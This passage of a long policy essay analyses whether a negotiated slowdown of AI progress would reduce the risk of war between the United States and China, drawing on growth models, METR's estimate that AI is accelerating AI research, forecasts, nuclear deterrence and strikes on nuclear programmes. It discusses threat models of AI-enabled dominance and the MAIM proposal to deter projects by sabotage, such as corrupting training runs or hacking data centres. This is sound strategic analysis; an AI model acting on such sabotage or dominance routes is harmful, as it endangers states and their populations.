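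Large training runs currently take three months or more, but developers can improve a model afterwards without repeating the run. A slowdown could require a minimum time between model generations, which would still apply when AI did the research. Ord mentions a similar option, enforced pauses at set levels of capability, among several possible restrictions.

### Leaders and followers

The bargaining problem is about relative power, so the example needs a second state. Suppose that B follows exactly the same curve as A, one year behind. When A reaches 4, it is 1.4 times as capable as B. When A reaches 16, B is at about 6.2, and the ratio is 2.6. B is still only a year behind, but a year is now worth much more progress. In general,

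ratio = 1 + s × lag × A's capability

Suppose a treaty halves s for both states. If B still has to do all the same research itself, its lag grows from one year to two. The two changes cancel out, and the ratio when A reaches 16 is still 2.6. If B's lag stays at one year, the ratio falls to 1.8. A joint slowdown of this size therefore narrows the gap only if the follower's lag less than doubles.

A slowdown may let followers catch up somewhat. They learn from published papers, the leader's products, spies and people who change jobs, and a limit on training need not slow any of these. The more a follower relies on its own research, the less a joint slowdown helps it catch up.

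How a limit ends can matter as much as how strict it is, and a limit that ends at a capability threshold can even widen the gap. Suppose that the treaty halves each state's speed only until that state reaches 8, and that B's lag has stretched to two years. A is freed from the limit first, and when it reaches 16 the ratio is 3.1, which is worse than with no treaty. If the limit instead ends for both states on the day A reaches 8, the ratio is 2.6 again.

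How much military power a ratio of 2 or 3 would bring is a separate question. The ratios also depend on the units of A, which nobody has agreed on. Ord thinks it is remarkably unclear whether A should measure intelligence or efficiency, and no benchmark settles that.

### Overhang

Critics of pauses worry that unused chips and ideas would pile up during a pause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

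If both trends continued through a two-year pause in training, the first run afterwards could use 16 times as much computing power and get about eight times as much out of each unit, a combined jump of more than a hundredfold. *GATE* starts from a lower growth rate for software efficiency, 70 percent a year, which would reduce the jump to about 46-fold.

The actual jump would probably be smaller still. Training runs have grown partly because developers spent more on them, and investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could train models on them. A pause that covered experiments would also slow the search for better methods. But the concern is still sound. In the s × A² example, suppose a pause stops progress at 8 for two years while the number of chips quadruples. If s rises in proportion to the number of chips, the step from 8 to 16 after the pause takes eight weeks instead of seven and a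 half months. If s rises only with the square root of the number of chips, it takes sixteen weeks.

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that a limit can cover the stockpiles too. A treaty could restrict chip production or require stored chips to be released gradually. It could also limit how fast capability rises, an option mentioned by Ord and by Chan and colleagues. A developer with stockpiled chips would then gain nothing from using them all at once, provided that others could verify what it was doing.

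Unpublished ideas are harder to deal with, because inspectors cannot count them. Unlike a limit on training, a limit on chips also holds back civilian uses of AI. A limit that slows training without stopping it builds up less of an overhang.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Until 2026, most evidence on whether AI speeds up research came from people's own impressions, which can be badly wrong. In its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes its randomised trial with software developers. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI tools from early 2025, yet they believed the tools made them faster. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer tools probably did speed developers up, but the trial method had become unreliable.

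Laboratories also publish figures on automation. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, AI wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the company makes progress. If the work left to people is the hard part, automating everything else may save little time.

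The most detailed study of the pace itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

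The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

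*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but think other factors played a larger part in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

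Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep useful information from competitors. Anthropic's own statements are also hard to interpret. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In an unpublished version of that report, the company's central estimate was slightly under two. It thought this was more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

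A doubling may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If the growth of computing power has not changed, methods must be improving about two and a half to three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
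2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, it may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits. But METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because it was small and partly because people answer such questions poorly. Cotra's figure depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments are equally important. If experiments mattered less, a smaller speed-up would be enough.

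Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work are a useful check on the benchmarks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would a colleague's work. The best two models scored 65 percent on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November on six models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest at the time. None met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

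These results don't contradict METR's, because an assistant that fails to do a whole job can still do most of it very quickly, and Anthropic's researchers supply the judgement it lacks. The results do suggest that AI models, at least those that companies have released, cannot yet do research without humans. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

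### A jump, or a steady acceleration?

METR's other well-known measure is the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The newsletter Understanding AI lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From each of these models to the next, the doubling time fell from about six months to about four, then about three.

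A few record-setting models are a rough guide, but a more careful reading of the earlier data shows a similar pattern. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He saw no very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded their training. Much of this acceleration came before AI was doing a large share of AI research, so a faster pace is not by itself evidence of self-improvement.

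Internal models that METR was able to include suggest that the rate of AI progress has risen, though the newer index scores could still reflect a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that public models alone could show a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with progress otherwise at the old rate.

The evidence therefore points to a recent and fairly steep acceleration at one company, with no jump so far. That is closer to what Christiano expected than to a sudden crossing, since AIs that do mediocre research have come first and companies are using them. But the evidence doesn't rule out a threshold. In the s × A² example, proportional growth only rises from 10 percent a year to 20 percent over the first five years, yet by then half the time before the runaway has passed. If Anthropic's progress followed such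 a curve and its pace doubled in the year to October 2026, the runaway would come about a year after that. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence within a year.

Other curves fit the same two measurements equally well. The pace might settle at twice the old rate, or it might rise by the same amount each year, reaching three times the old rate in 2027. Further measurements could distinguish these possibilities fairly soon. The builders of the Chicago reactor took readings as they added layers and used them to predict when the reaction would sustain itself. Similar predictions might be possible for AI if outsiders could see the data, and Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report it.

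### What forecasters made of it

The AI Futures Project, a group best known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. Kokotajlo also forecasts when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made little change to the forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

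METR's assessment then changed a great deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from it that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that by November. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, the researchers all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

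They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in the models' research judgement in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extending the speed-up reported by staff gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if they also assume that the speed-up in May was only 1.2 times.

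The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on the same few sources, chiefly METR's report and Anthropic's own data. A forecast that moves this far after one report could move back after the next. But it would be hard to justify planning as if the threshold were decades away. If the forecasters are even roughly right, any slowdown that starts in 2028 may start after AI has taken over the research, and the main question would then be whether a limit still works at that stage.

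### How large the current leads are

There is little direct evidence on the gap between American and Chinese models. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, which found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged the best closed ones by four months. The best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the figure is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

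The four-month estimate of the American lead could be too low or too high. American companies use stronger models internally than they release, so their lead in research may be longer than four months. Chinese companies may hold back models too. Benchmarks also overstate the ability of models tuned to them, and METR's difficulty in comparing Anthropic with other developers shows how much that can matter even within one country.

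A four-month lag is short by the standards of most weapons programmes, and in the s × A² example it would leave A only about 1.5 times as capable as B when A reached 16. But a lag measured in months understates a growing gap. If the leader doubles its pace, four months of its progress equals eight months at the old rate.

Whether the lag stays at four months depends partly on theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. China would still need enough chips to make full use of what it stole. Better security at American companies would prevent this theft, but a joint slowdown would then do less to narrow the gap between the two countries.

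## Strategic analyses: whether an AI lead becomes a decisive advantage

A company with a four-month lead in AI research has better software than its rivals, but that does not yet give its government power over rival states. To impose terms on a nuclear-armed state, the government would need new weapons or cyber tools in sufficient numbers, forces trained to use them, and a way to avoid nuclear retaliation. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage think AI would let its owner complete all of these steps quickly. Doubters usually point to a step that they think greater intelligence cannot speed up.

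### The case for abrupt dominance

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists Bostrom and Aschenbrenner among writers who think that whoever gets superintelligence first could take over the world. Bostrom based his argument on the speed of the takeoff, as described earlier, while Aschenbrenner compared the military advantage to that of nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes his prediction that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

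Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but think the main advantage of an AI lead would be developing and fielding new breakthroughs faster than anyone else. By the time a rival could counter one weapon, it might already face the next.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists four things that enthusiasts expect AI to provide: unstoppable offensive power, defences that even a large nuclear strike could not penetrate, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. These would not all arrive equally quickly, because some need little more than software while others need factories, satellites and years of construction.

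### Which steps stay slow

Fearon points out that even if an AI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, people would still have to build the factories, set up the production processes and settle many small policy questions. The armed forces would then have to make thousands more decisions as they learned to use the drones. The people making these decisions want different things and keep information to themselves, and Fearon doubts that a more intelligent AI can remove that difficulty. Mueller expects major economies and armed forces to take more than a few years to absorb advanced AI after it arrives.

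Suppose a weapon takes ten years to get from an idea to a trained force: three years of research and design, then seven of testing, construction and training. If AI does the research and design ten times as fast, the total falls to 7.3 years, and even instant research and design would only cut it to seven. AI might shorten the later steps too. If it halved them and did the research and design ten times as fast, the total would be 3.8 years, still much longer than a lead of a few months.

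The slow steps also shrink the lead. In the earlier example of two laboratories, the leader gained five years' worth of research while the follower was only six months behind. If each country then needs seven years to build the weapon its laboratory designed, the leader has it for only six months before the follower does. The leader will have thought of better weapons by then, but it has to build those as well.

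This reasoning is weaker if AI makes one country's factories much more productive than another's. Fearon accepts that AI's most important military effect may be on the defence industry of whichever country learns to use it best. He thinks success there would depend more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

Cyber tools don't have to be manufactured. If a tool takes a year of research and a month of preparation, AI that does the research ten times as fast would have the tool ready in just over two months. Fearon grants that a state could gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while, if it could find every flaw in its own systems that its rival had exploited and also shut down the rival's communications. He doesn't know whether that is realistic. If both sides had such tools, neither could be sure that its own systems would work, so a complicated attack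 would look riskier to both.

A state could also gain a useful military advantage without dominating anyone. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon expects better surveillance and firepower to favour defenders on the whole, because attackers must cross open ground. But he says defenders would need time to disperse and hide their forces, or to adopt the same technology. Even a modest delay could therefore be valuable against limited threats of this kind.

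### Defeating nuclear retaliation

Fearon sees only two ways AI could free a state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. The state could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them, or it could intercept practically every weapon after launch. *The Manhattan Trap* also argues that a decisive military advantage would have to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a state that expected to win a war might still be unwilling to lose even one major city.

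In a disarming strike, the attacker has to find and destroy the defender's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same time. If it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99 percent chance against each. Nobody could test such a plan in realistic conditions, so the attacker would not know whether its chance against each launcher was closer to 99 or 99.99 percent. The defender could make the strike harder by adding decoys.

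The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that launchers fail independently. A flaw in the system that carries launch orders could disable all hundred at once, so a cyberattack is the more worrying possibility. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. States can also isolate these systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now and use printed codes as a further check.

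Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve, because a bomb does not have to arrive by missile. A state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance or release them from underwater drones near its ports. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Missile defence was far from perfect at the time, so a country may start on countermeasures well before the threat is real, and those countermeasures have their own dangers.

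If retaliation remains possible, a lead in AI changes bargaining much less than it seems to. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which the sides bid by accepting more risk of escalation. A state with a weaker army can still prevail in a nuclear crisis if it cares more about what is at stake. In the bargaining models' terms, better AI would barely raise A's chance of prevailing on anything B considered vital.

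The main objection is that nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. *Triple Risk* compares people speculating about whether one could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon admits that an AI that could control commanders' minds would get around every safeguard, but considers this fanciful. He adds that if we allow any imaginable capability, the only policy that could protect us is destroying all AI research everywhere. *Triple Risk* replies that a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable, and gives the example of viruses before modern medicine.

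Fearon's case is strong against the methods he discusses, such as better sensors, missiles and interceptors. Neither his case nor the reply includes an estimate of the danger from methods that nobody has thought of, so a government deciding whether to attack a rival's AI project would have to make its own.

### What sudden dominance would require

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts for the sake of argument that AI could give a state dominance, and describes what this would require, including breaking nuclear deterrence and an extremely rapid leap in military capability. If the improvement were gradual, other states could develop their own systems and roughly keep up.

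A leader might still gain a decisive advantage gradually, but the paper gives two reasons to think this unlikely. States that were falling behind would see it coming, and could attack the leader's project or steal from it long before the advantage became decisive. Gradual improvements also tend to spread across borders, so a country does not have to be at the frontier to remain competitive.

This helps the case for a slowdown, but only if the slowdown really turns the leap into a gradual rise.

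The paper then asks how a state could race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war, and finds three ways:

- Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is. In that case they would not be racing either, and the main reason for the race would disappear.
- It might hide how far it had got. This would be difficult for a project that used so much electricity, equipment and skilled labour.
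- Its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, which would require a dangerously close race.

The last of these fits the present situation better than the paper's warning suggests. If Chinese models are only about four months behind, leaders in Beijing may well think they can catch up. Mueller suggests they might even be content to follow closely and copy, expecting to make better use of the technology once it exists. A slowdown would preserve that reason for patience if it kept the race close, but not if it let the leader pull ahead.

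Espionage creates a related problem for the leader. If spies can steal its work, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, rivals can keep up and the advantage never becomes decisive. If the leader keeps spies out, rivals have more reason to use force. Better security can therefore make an attack more likely, even though it is a sensible precaution against terrorists and criminals.

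### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using this danger as a deterrent. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might secretly corrupt a training run, hack a data centre, or bomb it.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) takes its name from Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages its rival's project before the rival has the dangerous system. Hendrycks and Khoja say this means the saboteur needs no way to retaliate and does not have to reveal its identity. They hope the threat of sabotage will hold back the most dangerous projects for some years, while states work out a more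 stable arrangement with inspections.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear red line. A state knows when someone has attacked it with nuclear weapons, but AI progress has no equally obvious moment. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the proposal falls short of the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond.

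Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do have a red line, which is the point at which a large number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human help. They also think a red line can be somewhat vague. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a cyberattack that caused a blackout, while a laboratory could replace its last human researchers over several months without outsiders knowing when it crossed the line.

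Another objection is that sabotage may not be feasible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the American policy research organisation RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent them from striking. He and RAND colleagues have written that a standoff over such sabotage could become a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side scrutinising the other's research almost to the point of paranoia.

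Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is easier than this, because modern data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They propose starting with mild interference and escalating only if the rival carries on. They also argue that the dangers Mazarr describes come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

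That last point seems right, since states would have reasons to attack whether or not anyone had named the practice. But it does not show that announcing the threat makes things safer. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Mild sabotage of a Chinese or American project would target a country that has them, and that country might not be able to tell whether more attacks were coming.

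### Would slower progress make the threat more credible?

A state can stop a project only if it has time to notice the project, check the evidence, reach a decision and act. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections in which AI takes months or years to go from doing its own research to superintelligence, which they think leaves plenty of time for sabotage. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis, fears that this transition could take only days or weeks.

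In the earlier example of runaway growth, the step from a capability of 8 to 16 took seven and a half months, or fifteen with a proportional slowdown. If B needs ten months to respond, the threat of sabotage is believable only with the slowdown. If Abecassis is right and the whole process takes two weeks, the slowdown would have to make it take more than twenty times as long to give B those ten months.

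But having more time can also make it harder for B to decide to act. In the first month after A's capability reaches 8, it rises by 7 percent without a slowdown and by about 3 percent with the pace halved. B has little reason to start a dangerous confrontation over one month's progress, and the same is true the next month. In the bargaining models, the main advantage of a gradual shift was that B could wait without losing much, but this weakens deterrence because A can see it too and may conclude that B will never act.

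Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, even without a slowdown. He thinks there will therefore be no single moment at which one state could take control, so he sees little use for MAIM. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing, and make their societies more resilient.

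An agreed limit could reduce the difficulty by setting a line where no natural one exists. If two states had agreed that nobody would let AI run its own research without inspectors present, B would only need to know whether A had broken the agreement, rather than judge whether A's latest 3 percent was the dangerous one. The rule would make the threat of sabotage more credible, and the slower pace would give B time to check. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence and verification to develop together in this way, starting with spying and ending with inspections.

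A slowdown would also help the potential victim. In two years, A could spread its chips over more sites, guard its laboratories better and stockpile spare parts. Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to protect their projects in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite, that states hide, disperse and harden their facilities to make an attack pointless. Either policy could keep the peace, but a slowdown would strengthen MAIM only if the projects stayed exposed to attack throughout.

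### Whether states would attack, and on what evidence

*Triple Risk* gives several reasons why states might hold back, besides the disbelief and the fear of a nuclear-armed rival already mentioned. Cyberattacks may only interrupt a large AI programme. Striking data centres would be more effective, but it would mean bombing China or the United States.

But the paper also gives serious reasons why a government might attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. An attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the risk because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States might fight over it anyway.

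The paper uses this to criticise Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States gets well ahead, spends part of its lead on safety and then negotiates from strength. The plan seems to assume that China will not attack in the meantime, and that the United States can then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses. But a lead big enough for the plan to work would also give China the strongest reason to stop it.

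A perceived AI advantage can raise the risk of war even if it isn't real. AI is harder to count than missiles, and tests of its ability are often inaccurate, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. Both might enter a war expecting to win, or one might do so without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems. *Triple Risk* notes that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. Mueller says that, for deterrence, leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than how fast it is actually approaching.

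A government would not have to be certain that a rival will gain a decisive advantage to go to war, either. In the earlier bargaining illustration, B attacked when it saw a 40 percent chance of a jump in A's power. Even if Fearon is right that AI will never overcome nuclear deterrence, a government that sees a 40 percent chance that he is wrong might still go to war.

So far, neither government seems to be thinking this way. Mazarr reports that American officials expect to stay ahead, and that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He warns that a single, obvious threshold could change their minds. If so, a slowdown that prevented sudden releases would help, because leaders would have fewer reasons for alarm.

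Kreps's argument for faster progress bears on the same beliefs. Her precedent is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through repeated crises. But she also assumes that governments can observe test results and the scale of training. Her argument is strongest against a slow race in secret. A slowdown with inspections would provide much of the transparency she hopes to get from speed.

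Brundage draws almost the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after long work on strategy, diplomacy and contact between the two militaries, but he thinks AI could transform the situation in weeks or months. A state that believed it was about to pass a point of no return might strike on incomplete information. Slower progress would give it more time to find out whether that point existed.

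### What a slowdown changes along the chain

The cyber tool in the earlier example takes a year of research and a month of preparation. In this version, A's AI starts doing research ten times as fast as people did. B is six months behind and relies on its own research, so halving everyone's pace would double its lag to a year. B can also protect itself without advanced AI, for instance by isolating its launch systems, which would take eight months from the day A's AI takes over the research.

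| Months | No slowdown | Pace halved |
|---|---|---|
| Until A has the tool | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Until B has protected its systems | 8 | 8 |
| B is exposed, if this protection works | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| B is exposed, if only a tool of its own would protect it | 6 | 12 |

The slowdown shortens the dangerous period if B has a defence that doesn't depend on matching A's AI. Otherwise it makes things worse, because A keeps its monopoly for twice as long. Fearon lists many countermeasures, most of them available to a state without advanced AI. They make a slowdown seem less urgent, but they also strengthen the case for one. In this example, slowing AI progress to a sixth of its pace would let B finish its defences before A had the tool.

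B could also prepare faster. If it needed four months instead of eight, it would be exposed for only 1.8 months, even without a slowdown. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new capabilities, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace. Faster preparation and a slowdown can work together, since halving the pace as well would reduce B's exposure to less than three weeks.

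A slowdown hardly matters for the weapon that needed seven years of testing, construction and training. Halving the pace of AI research would delay the weapon by less than four months, and B would finish its eight months of preparation years before it arrived. Someone who thinks that every route to dominance depends on factory production, and that the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons will survive, should expect a slowdown to change little except the date. The main military benefit of a slowdown would be extra time to adjust to smaller threats, such as better targeting around Taiwan.

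A slowdown is most useful if AI could produce a dangerous advantage within months, mainly through software, and rivals could use the extra time to prepare defences or sabotage. It only postpones the crisis if the limit on AI progress ends once AI does the research, or if the decisive step takes only days. It also only postpones the crisis if the sole effective defence is equally good AI, unless the slowdown lets the follower catch up.

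## The historical record of power shifts and negotiated limits

In the earlier illustration, where war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, power has to shift by about 25 percentage points in a year to make war certain. The balance between great powers has rarely moved nearly that fast. Powell found that the largest one-year shift between two great powers from 1816 to 1990 was 6.8 percent. Of the pairs not at war with each other, only 0.73 percent had an annual change of more than 5 percent.

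If a shift of 6.8 percent moved the odds of victory by 6.8 points, war would be certain, even between very patient states, only if fighting destroyed less than about 6 percent of the stakes, which is implausible for a great-power war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, also call large and rapid economic shifts extremely rare. They add that the weaker side started most of the great wars of the twentieth century, sometimes while it was still rising. The simple preventive theory doesn't predict that, because a rising state should want to wait.

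So economic growth alone has probably caused few preventive wars, but the figures are a poor guide to new weapons. The index of national power that political scientists use most often counts troops, military spending, steel, energy and population, so the first atomic bomb barely changed it. A sudden advantage from AI would not show up there until it changed the size of an economy or an army. Yearly figures also miss the slow, cumulative shifts that can rule out a deal in Krainin's model.

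### Do expected shifts lead to war?

Leaders act on what they expect, which no index measures. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used the forecasts as a stand-in for leaders' expectations. They found that states were more likely to start wars against rivals with a growing chance of winning later.

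This result supports the theory behind the slowdown proposal. However, the forecasts come from a formula, and actual leaders may have expected something quite different. The result also doesn't show how big an expected shift has to be before war becomes likely, which someone designing a slowdown would want to know.

The starting balance of power also seems to matter. *Unfair fights*, which extends the bargaining models, concludes that preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides begin very unequal. A state that is far stronger than its rival can attack with few losses and be fairly sure of winning. Rivals close to parity have less reason to risk a war, even if one is about to overtake the other. Power transition theory holds roughly the opposite. If *Unfair fights* is right, the United States and China are less likely to fight a preventive war than they appear to be, because they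 are close to parity.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the closest historical parallel to a rival's AI project because a first nuclear weapon is an abrupt gain in power that other states can often see coming. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. (Kreps also thinks faster AI development could be more stable.) States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

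Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how the Kennedy administration considered destroying China's nuclear plants, possibly with tactical nuclear weapons, and how the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's in 1994. Both held back, partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. India never struck, partly because it feared condemnation.

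The two findings are compatible because the statistics group serious consideration of an attack with actual attacks. Retaliation may do little to stop governments from planning attacks but still stop many from carrying them out. Attacks outside an existing war have been rare. In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two since 1941, both by Israel, against Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007.

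In the same article they judged an attack on Iran less likely than news coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025. The attack counts against their forecast, but it hardly undermines their reasoning, because that premise no longer held after Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes twice in 2024. Horschig, in *Turning a Blind Eye*, had already found that preventive attacks on nuclear programmes became more common between 1942 and 2023.

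Attacks on nuclear programmes have delayed them less than advocates hoped. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks and found that peacetime raids caused modest delays. Wartime raids did worse, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The most successful attackers struck long before a bomb was near, when an attack was also hardest to justify. Even a successful raid could backfire. According to Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme.

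The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage would face the same difficulty. Early sabotage would do the most good, but the target could plausibly say that it had been doing ordinary research, and might continue in secret. The targets would also be far more dangerous. Countries have several times considered attacking the facilities of a state that already had the bomb, but the only attempt Fuhrmann describes was in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed by a wide margin.

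### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with the most powerful weapon yet made until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. This monopoly is the closest modern precedent for the abrupt lead that opponents of a slowdown expect from AI. During those four years, the United States neither launched a preventive war nor imposed its terms on the Soviet Union.

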